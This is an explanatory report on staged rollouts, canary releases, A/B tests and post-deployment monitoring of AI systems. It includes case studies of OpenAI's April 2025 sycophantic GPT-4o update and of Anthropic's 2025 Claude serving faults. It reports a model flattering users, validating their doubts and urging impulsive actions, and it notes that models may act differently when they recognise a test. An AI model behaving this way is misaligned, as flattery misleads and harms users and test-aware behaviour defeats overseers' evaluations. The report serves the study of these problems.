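# Staged rollout and post-deployment monitoring of AI systems: what they reveal that testing misses

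## Why tests and real use differ, and how releases are watched

Staged rollout means releasing a system to successively larger or less restricted groups of users, with a decision before each step. Post-deployment monitoring means systematically observing a system's behaviour, use and effects after release. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) combine both with pre-deployment evaluation, which covers any test of a model before its intended users receive it. These tests range from benchmarks (fixed sets of problems with a score) to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke a failure).

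The practice of monitoring software in use predates modern AI. By 2008 the software industry was converging on DevOps, which combines developing software with running it, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Machine learning later got its own variant, MLOps. Neither transfers fully to AI systems. An ordinary program does what its code specifies, so a test that passes today should pass tomorrow. An AI system's behaviour depends on its code, data and model together, according to *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (Alenezi, 2026), where SDLC stands for software development lifecycle. A pass is therefore a judgement from a finite sample, and a system that passed in spring can fail in autumn, even if nobody has modified it, because the inputs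 it receives have changed.

### Where the difference comes from

A test result is an average over inputs that a tester chose. Let f(x) be the chance that a model fails on input x, Q(x) that input's share of the test set, and P(x) its share of real use. The test estimates the sum of Q(x)f(x) over all inputs, while the failure rate in real use is the sum of P(x)f(x). Distribution shift is the difference between Q and P. Suppose a model fails on 10% of messages that mix two languages and on 0.1% of all others. If mixed messages make up 1% of the test set, the measured failure rate is about 0.2%. If they make up 20% of real messages, the same model's failure rate in use is about 2.1%, roughly ten times as high.

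In *CIRCLE*, a proposal for evaluating AI in the settings where people use it, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) attribute much of the gap between tests and real use to habit. They say evaluators rely on static datasets and canned prompts, and treat differences among real users as noise to remove. Estimating how a model responds to even a single input takes more than one trial, because a generative model can give different answers to the same prompt.

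Tests also tend to leave out the things a model connects to. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) write in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that a modern AI model usually sits in a pipeline with data sources and other automated systems, so a benchmark score for the model gives a narrow view of the whole. Some of those connections are dangerous to test. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers who run large services, gives the example of a billing system. Artificial test traffic might cause it to contact card providers and charge real customers, which changes records outside the program. If testers avoid that path, it goes untested. Tools can also expand what a model is able to do in ways that are hard to predict, which is one reason Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment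 Monitoring of AI* that evaluation before release is insufficient. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, similarly describe frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, because the capabilities of the most advanced systems depend on context, prompting and tools.

Most tests are short, and some failures need time. Schwartz and colleagues use a school as their example: teachers and pupils may come to defer to a chatbot's judgement over a term, although no single answer from it is wrong. A test that scores answers one at a time cannot register that. Length matters in a simpler way for agents, which are models that carry out tasks of many steps with tools. If each step independently carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an error the agent cannot recover from, a ten-step test fails about 1% of the time and a thousand-step job about 63% of the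 time. (These figures are illustrative too.)

Users also change their behavior as they learn how a system responds. For example, a shop's support bot might grant refunds more readily to customers who mention a lawyer. The test set might contain only a handful of such messages, but many more customers will send them once word gets round. Vadlamani and colleagues list this among the dynamics that are difficult to anticipate during development. They also cite Tay, the chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in 2016, as an example of unintended use. Users drew it into posting abuse, and Microsoft withdrew it within about a day.

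The last difference is that a model may recognise a test. A tester might give it the email account of an invented company, with an executive's password in the first message. Few real accounts look like that, and a model that recognises the set-up may act more carefully than it would in a real inbox. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, or its stated belief that it is. Rao and colleagues note that models have sometimes detected evaluations, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. Detection alone does not show this, because a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour. It can also change its behaviour without mentioning the test.

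Better tests can narrow some of these differences. Drawing test inputs from real requests moves Q towards P, and developers can pay to run longer tasks with realistic tools. It is harder to sample how users will adapt to a system they have not yet used.

### The life of a release

The methods below appear roughly in the order they are used, from a finished candidate to a system in general use. They overlap in practice. A canary release is often the first step of a staged rollout, and a rollback can come at any point after it.

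| Method | What happens | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow deployment | The new version runs on live inputs, but its outputs take no effect | What would it do with real requests? |
| Canary release | A small share of live traffic goes to the new version and the rest stays on the old one | Does it have a fault that shows early? |
| Staged rollout | Successively larger or less restricted groups receive it, with a decision before each step | Is it ready for the next group? |
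| A/B test | The developer assigns users at random to two versions | Which does better on the chosen measures? |
| Rollback | Users return to an earlier version after somebody finds a fault | How fast can the developer undo the change? |
| Usage analysis | Analysts study production traffic (real requests with their responses), usually in aggregate | What do people do with the system, and how does it behave there? |
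| Incident report | Somebody records harm or near-harm for the developer, an authority or a public database | What went wrong for people? |

Shadow deployment tests a new version without exposing users to it. In the variant that Google calls traffic teeing, the production system answers each request while a copy goes to the candidate, whose response engineers discard or compare with the real one. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) upgraded the skills of a simulated robot arm over six rounds, with 15 random seeds. They report that 40% of regressions (faults that the new version introduced) were found in shadow deployment after isolated sandbox tests had missed them. This figure comes from simulated manipulation tasks, so it would be rash to apply it to chatbots. Conversations are also difficult to shadow because a user's second message responds to the old version's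 answer, so the shadow version is soon continuing an exchange it would not have had. Deployment simulation is a closely related method that replays the openings of past conversations through an unreleased model.

A canary release exposes only a few people to a new version. In Google's worked example, a faulty version fails on 20% of the requests it handles. If it received all traffic, 20% of all requests would fail, but if it receives 5% of traffic, only 1% fail. An overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary background errors, so engineers have to break the figures down by version. The fault is then unmistakable, because the canary's error rate is 20% and the control's is near zero. The chapter advises against simply comparing the service before and after a change, because people use a service differently on a Monday than on a Sunday.

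A canary's usefulness depends mostly on how long it runs and what it measures. Google recommends a small first stage judged on clear signs of failure, such as crashes and failed requests, then larger stages for subtler measures, with perhaps a dozen measures at most. Thresholds need to be strict enough to catch bad versions without rejecting good ones. The canary also has to run longer than at least one unit of the work it is judging, which takes seconds for a web request but may take days for an AI agent on a long job. At Meta, automated health checks determine whether each phase of a rollout proceeds, and *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) describes tracking how often each check's alarms are right and how many real faults it catches.

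*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022), which uses Netflix as its example of a company at risk, notes that certain slowdowns may appear only under production workloads. An ordinary significance test assumes a single look at the data, so an engineer who checks a release every minute and stops at the first alarming result will raise far more false alarms than the nominal 5%. The sequential tests in the paper's title keep the error rate under control however often anyone checks.

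These methods were developed for software whose failures are easy to count. A language model returns the same "success" code for a wrong or harmful answer as for a good one, so the standard canary measures can miss the problem. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) says that there has been little formal study of how canary methods apply to model releases when inputs drift. The inputs are changing while the versions are compared, it says, and the drift that prompted the new version may have distorted the comparison.

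Like a canary release, an A/B test splits traffic between two versions. In Alenezi's account, canaries compare quality, delay and cost, while A/B tests measure effects on the business. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so if the chosen measures differ by more than chance would explain, the version caused the difference. The test can't show effects on anything the developer didn't choose to measure.

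These comparisons happen during a staged rollout. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes how an ordinary product releases a change to growing samples of users, from none to all, using feature flags, which are switches in the code that determine whether a given user sees the change. When a developer picks the early groups by hand, such as trusted researchers or paying companies, those groups can differ from the public that comes later. Finding no problems in them is therefore weaker evidence than finding none in a random sample of the same size.

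Rolling back to an earlier version is sometimes easy. A company that keeps the old version running beside the new one can redirect traffic to it almost immediately, though this requires twice the machinery. But a model may depend on particular prompts, search indexes or data transformations, and Alenezi argues that the whole configuration must be rolled back together. In robot experiments by Qin and colleagues, rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which behaviour drifted after activation, even in simulation. Rollback also can't recall emails that an agent has already sent.

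### How many interactions it takes

Suppose a developer runs n independent interactions and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0, and for small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

A system that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could therefore still have a failure rate of up to about 1 in 3,300. The same rule gives the number of interactions needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure: n ≈ 3/p, where p is the failure rate. A 1-in-100,000 failure takes about 300,000 interactions, and a 1-in-10-million failure takes about 30 million. Most test suites can't run 30 million interactions, but that volume is ordinary for a popular service.

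The rule also shows which failures a canary is likely to find. If a hypothetical service has ten million interactions a day and its canary handles 1% of them, the canary handles 100,000 a day. It would need three days to have a 95% chance of encountering a failure that occurs once in 100,000 interactions, and 300 days for one that occurs once in 10 million. After full release, reaching the same chance for the rarer failure would take three days, but the failure would then affect users at large.

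This bound depends on two assumptions. The interactions must be independent, and a thousand variations on one test prompt provide much less evidence than a thousand separate trials. They must also come from the population of interest, P, because a clean record on Q bounds the failure rate on Q and provides little information about P.

Seeing a failure once is easier than showing that a new version is worse than the old one. If the old version fails once in 1,000 interactions and the new one twice, detecting the difference takes roughly 23,500 interactions with each version, by the usual sample-size formula (5% significance, 80% power). If the rates are 1 and 2 in 100,000, it takes about 2.35 million with each.

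The arithmetic so far has assumed that somebody recognises a failure on sight. At millions of interactions a day, nobody reads them all, so a detector, often another AI model, flags likely failures. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless interactions that it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are real failures matters most to a reviewer, and it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the failure is.

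As an illustration, suppose an AI system handles ten million interactions and fails in 1 of every 100,000. A detector that catches 90% of the failures, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, would be respectable.

| | Interactions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Of about 10,090 flags, 90 (about 0.9%) are real failures. A reviewer reads more than a hundred flags for each one, and another ten failures are never flagged.

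The flags also give a poor estimate of the failure rate. Counting every flag as a failure gives a rate of about 1 in 1,000, which is a hundred times too high. Subtracting the expected false alarms helps only if the false-alarm rate is known very precisely, because a 1% relative error in that rate changes the count by 100 flags, as many as there are real failures. If a second check had the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate but made unrelated mistakes, running it on everything the first one flagged would leave about 81 real failures and 10 false alarms. Two AI models with similar training may well make the same mistakes, which would reduce the gain.

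### What monitors collect

Stein and colleagues divide monitoring data into three kinds. Integration and usage data cover which applications build on a model and which industries adopt it. Their example is the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses. Application usage data, such as logs and user feedback, cover what happens inside an application. Impact and incident data cover effects on people and society, including near-misses, and come from incident reports, surveys of affected groups and indicators such as employment.

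The paper argues that these sources are most useful when someone combines them. For example, usage data might show that many employers screen job applications with the same few AI systems, so that one system's bias against certain names would disadvantage the same applicant at many firms. Neither one employer's logs nor a single complaint would show this.

These kinds of data are hard to join because different parties hold them. Companies that host models usually have the integration data, and application developers have the usage data. Hosts also process much of the usage data, but their customers expect them not to look at it, and figures on who uses what are commercially sensitive. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, anyone with suitable hardware can run it, and there may be no central host to ask for data.

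Rao and colleagues give the fullest recent account of how patchy collection is. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops in 2025, attended by experts from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 from outside government. They sort monitoring by what it checks: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Infrastructure and compliance received the least attention in both the workshops and the papers. Human interaction took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the papers, while security took up a larger share of the papers. The report suggests this may mean human factors are underexplored. The report doesn't include a comparable count of what companies actually collect, and those shares could look quite different from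 the shares of what people discussed and wrote about.

Its qualitative findings are more informative and cover all three kinds of data. A model developer may not know how its model is being used unless the company deploying it monitors that use and shares the information. Logs exist but are scattered across distributed systems. The correct answers needed to judge a live system's outputs are often late, expensive or unavailable, so a company can hold millions of records of outputs and still not know how often they were right. Workshop participants also complained about a lack of incentives to report incidents. The public incident databases each apply their own criteria, and one participant described incidents as "so dependent on news coverage". A rise in recorded incidents can therefore reflect either more harm or more news coverage.

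## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: an A/B test that approved a sycophantic model

In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic. A sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

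When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The exchange appears in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times account based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI was more worried that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had gone through several kinds of review, including an A/B test in which users preferred it.

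### What the reviews found

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025) describes how the company prepared updates to GPT-4o. It had released five major ones since May 2024. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model and reviewed that model.

| Review | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
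| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talking with the model at length | Some testers felt that it was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide | Good enough for the model to reach the A/B test |
| Small A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users liked it |

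None of these reviews included a test for sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already discouraged the behaviour. Some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

The two accounts differ on how clearly the testers objected. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report stronger objections. The update, which staff called HH, was one of a handful of candidates that had scored highest on intelligence and safety. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user. Three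 employees told the reporters that the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's account may describe the formal test reports accurately but leave out what staff were telling each other.

The accounts agree that OpenAI knew some expert testers had doubts and launched the model because the users who tried it had responded well. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was overruling those doubts on the basis of automated evaluations and A/B tests.

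### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday 27 April, when every user already had the new version, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, about three days after the rollout began, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours and ended about five days after the rollout began.

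OpenAI responded this quickly because users complained immediately and in public. It was less likely to hear about people who enjoyed the flattery or believed it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, its investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. OpenAI had received an earlier warning in March, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders got a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

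The rollback restored a version from late March called GG, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. It also adjusted the system prompt of the version that stayed in use, although system prompts have a more limited effect than further training, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

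The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The HH update was live for only a few days, so it can't account for most of what happened that spring and summer. A list of cases also doesn't establish how far any version of the model contributed to them.

### The suspected causes

OpenAI's explanation starts with reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory of past conversations and included fresher data.

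OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It believed that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. The published account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

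OpenAI had begun relying on user preferences before April. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of responses, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Versions that relied heavily on this data did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users liked the model, and engineers kept using the data in later updates despite warnings from some staff.

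### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

A larger sample makes an A/B test less likely to pick the wrong winner by chance and more likely to reveal rare faults, but it doesn't help when the fault improves the metrics. OpenAI measured approval and use, and sycophancy can raise both.

In a hypothetical test, the developer counts the share of conversations that users approve of. The old and new versions are equally good in nine out of ten conversations, and users approve of 70% of those. In the remaining tenth, the user has a bad plan or a mistaken belief. The old version goes along with it in 20% of these conversations, and the new version in 50%. Users approve of 60% of these conversations with the old version and 80% with the new one.

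Overall approval is then 69% for the old version (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60%) and 71% for the new one. But the new version gives bad advice in 5% of all conversations, compared with 2% for the old one. The table shows what happens as the test grows.

| Conversations per version | Measured lead of the new version, with 95% margin | Chance that the new version comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 ± 12.7 points | about 62% |
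| 1,000 | 2 ± 4.0 points | about 84% |
| 10,000 | 2 ± 1.3 points | about 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 ± 0.13 points | practically certain |

With 1,000 conversations per version, the developer still has about a 16% chance of keeping the better model by luck, and with a million it has none. But 1,000 per version would be enough if people graded the conversations for bad advice. They would find about 50 cases from the new version and 20 from the old one, a gap that chance would rarely produce.

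Return visits have a similar weakness. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back to HH daily. People may return to a chatbot because it helps them or because they have come to depend on it, and the count goes up either way. In late 2024, researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a good reason not to treat frequent use as a sign of benefit, though it doesn't show that heavy use caused harm, since already lonely people may use a chatbot more.

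User preferences can also fail to reveal an improvement. OpenAI has since tested "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that only become clear over time. In everyday chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between responses with and without the feature, so a developer relying on preference alone would have had no reason to add it.

### Evidence that people prefer sycophantic answers

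The example depends on sycophancy raising approval, and there is good experimental evidence that it does. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, which brought the total to 2,405 people.

In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of GPT-4o, one instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. In the other two experiments, people imagined themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They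 then read a reply that sided with either the writer or the forum's readers.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality across the three experiments. In the live chats, they also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. But the sycophantic replies left them more convinced that they were right, by about 1 point on a 7-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one. A thumbs-up count would show none of this harm, most of which would fall on someone who wasn't in the conversation.

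Participants saw either validation or disapproval, with no neutral condition, so part of the higher rating for validation may reflect a dislike of being told off. It is harder to say how much people prefer sycophancy to a tactful, balanced answer. When the researchers tried neutral responses, people often read them as agreement. All the participants were in the United States, and norms about frankness differ elsewhere.

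The researchers also tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum in which readers had found the writer at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, before the April update. Sycophancy was already common by then, and even with a better measure, an A/B test against the previous model could only have shown whether it was getting worse.

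### Choosing by approval is a form of optimisation

It is tempting to think of training as the stage that changes a model and of an A/B test as a neutral check afterwards. But a developer who makes several candidates and releases the one that users like best is also optimising for approval. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for individual answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) In a method called best-of-N, a model writes N answers to a prompt, a reward model trained on human preferences scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The model itself doesn't change. They prove that this alters the rate of sycophantic answers by

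N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Here g is 1 for a sycophantic answer and 0 for any other, and U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when sycophantic answers tend to have higher values of U^(N−1) than other answers. When N is large, U^(N−1) is close to zero for all but the highest-scoring answers, so the covariance depends mainly on whether sycophantic answers are overrepresented among those.

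The researchers used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's reply. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Having the reward model choose from more responses made the selected answer more sycophantic on those questions and more accurate on the rest. Selecting by approval is therefore useful for many questions, which helps explain why developers keep doing it. The percentages are only a rough guide to ChatGPT, because these were not OpenAI's reward models and the researchers had instructed the model to agree or to correct.

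The same reasoning applies to whole models. Suppose that candidate models vary in usefulness and in sycophancy, that the two traits are unrelated, and that both raise approval equally. On average, the more popular of two candidates will be 0.4 standard deviations more sycophantic than a typical candidate, and the most popular of ten will be 1.1 standard deviations more sycophantic. The chosen model will also be more useful by the same amount, so the developer sees a real improvement and has little reason to suspect that sycophancy has increased too.

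OpenAI used user approval twice in the April update, as a reward in training and as a test before launch. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on a test of approval, regardless of the training's other effects. Thumbs ratings may be especially biased because the person who wrote the message also judges the answer. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that using these ratings produces more sycophantic models than using independent raters would, since users with a mistaken belief will tend to reward answers that agree with it.

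### What OpenAI changed and what it measured afterwards

OpenAI promised in May to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and publish known limitations with each update. For some releases, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase to get direct feedback from users before launch. Volunteers can describe what bothers them, which counts of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't capture, but they may not resemble the users most at risk from the chatbot.

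OpenAI had sycophancy tests in place by August 2025, when it released GPT-5. During training, OpenAI had scored the model's responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of prompts, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. OpenAI also ran early A/B tests, the same method that had failed in April, but this time it measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses. Sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

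These are the company's own preliminary figures. A model trained against a sycophancy score may also learn to avoid only the kinds that the score detects. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection. It accepts that less blatant sycophancy is a large improvement in the short term, but warns that the behaviour could become harder for users to notice.

OpenAI created tests for emotional reliance and for responses to delusions or mania only after GPT-5's launch, then ran them on the August version. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that 50.7% of that version's responses were acceptable for emotional reliance and 27.3% for mental health. An updated model released on 3 October scored 97.6% and 92.6%. The improvement is large partly because OpenAI chose test cases that its existing models handled badly, so a model that merely failed on different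 cases would also have scored better. OpenAI had earlier said in *Helping people when they need it most* that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer inadequate responses than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. That can be true despite the August version's poor score, but it gave little idea of how much room for improvement remained.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives estimates from real use. The last column multiplies each user share by the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

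| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Implied users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added. OpenAI warns that small differences in method could change the figures considerably, because when real cases are this rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. The figures describe ChatGPT's users and don't show how many of them it harmed. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, because far more people are prone to delusional thinking than show signs of a crisis in any given week.

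The evidence that responses improved is better, though most of it also comes from OpenAI. The company estimates that the October update produced 65% fewer inadequate responses in real traffic than the August version for both mental health and self-harm, and about 80% fewer for emotional reliance. Clinicians it recruited compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations and found 39–52% fewer undesirable responses. They agreed 71–77% of the time, which suggests that even experts find these answers hard to judge.

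Outside testers reached similar conclusions. The non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but said that it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT group also found that it had improved significantly in simulated crises but was still weak when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

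The commercial pressure behind the April decision persisted. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

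## Claude's faults of August and September 2025: what a canary release missed

Users can get worse answers from a model that nobody has changed. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, degraded some of its responses. Users began complaining in early August, Anthropic began investigating late that month, and the last fixes went out in mid-September. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic's engineering account of the failures, describes the faults and explains why the company's usual checks missed them.

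### Three overlapping faults

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers use it through Anthropic's apps and API (which lets other programs send requests), or through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Answers should be equally good on every chip and service, so engineers have to check each change on every combination.

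| Fault | Models | Began | Share of requests | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix deployed 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Not published | 2 September |
| Compiler error in token selection | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) | Not published | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

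The routing fault involved servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or parts of words). From 5 August, some short requests went to these servers and came back with worse answers. Anthropic doesn't explain why the answers were worse. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-input servers. Two days later, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted peaked at 16%, twenty times the original figure.

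The fault affected some users much more than others because routing was "sticky". A user whose first message reached the wrong server would probably have later ones sent there too. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. On Bedrock the share of misrouted Sonnet 4 requests peaked at 0.18%, and on Vertex AI it stayed below 0.0004%.

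A configuration error on the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. A model generates text by giving each possible next token a probability and drawing one at random. The error occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply. Other users got obvious syntax errors in code. Neither this error nor the compiler error affected Bedrock or Vertex AI.

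The compiler error had a longer history. A compiler translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024 Anthropic added a workaround after finding that its TPU system sometimes dropped the most probable token. This happened because different steps of the calculation used different numerical precision and could rank different tokens first. In late August engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in "approximate top-k", a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes (the number of requests a chip processes together) and model configurations, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

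### How engineers judge a canary

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measures and spot checks by engineers, and deploys them to small canary groups first. Comparing a canary with a control group, which stays on the old version, is fair only if the two groups are otherwise alike. Google warns that if the canary's machines are older or busier than the control's, the results partly reflect the difference in machines. The period measured also has to fit the canary's duration. A count of errors over the past hour, read during a 30-minute canary, includes errors from before the canary started.

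Engineers then set an alarm threshold, the gap between the groups at which they stop the release. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, suggests starting with a pass mark of 95 and a "marginal" mark of 75, which each team should adjust by experiment. Each added measure raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team tracks a dozen unrelated measures, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless release has a 46% chance of setting off at least one.

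The amount of traffic limits how small a fault the comparison can detect. Suppose the old version fails on 10 of every 100,000 requests and the new one on 20. The 3/n rule doesn't help here, because the old version fails too and a single failure proves nothing. The number of requests needed in each of two equal groups is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

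Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power, or the chance of detecting a real rise, at 80%. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.0002, n is about 235,000. The developer would expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one.

On a service with a million requests a day, a 1% canary handles 10,000 a day, so it takes about 24 days to collect the roughly 240,000 requests needed when the canary and control groups are the same size. Using all the remaining traffic as the control roughly halves the wait, because the old version's failure rate is then known almost exactly. With equal groups, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% more than doubles the number of canary requests needed, to about 512,000, which takes 51 days.

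Real canaries are much shorter. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives a typical length of a few hours to a day, which is enough to detect a fivefold rise in crashes but not subtler changes. In one day, the expected number of failures in the example's 1% canary would be two instead of one.

A 10% canary would collect the 235,000 requests in under two and a half days, instead of the 24 days a 1% canary takes, and would expose the same number of requests to the new version. But if the new version is badly broken, the 10% canary causes ten times as many failures each minute until somebody stops it.

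### The problem with looking every day

Few engineers would wait 24 days to check a canary, but checking it daily for that long with an ordinary significance test raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 25%. Even when the versions are identical, the measured gap between them fluctuates as data arrive, and each check is another chance to find it large enough to look significant. Johari and Pekelis (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, call such repeated testing a "particularly pernicious" form of p-value hacking.

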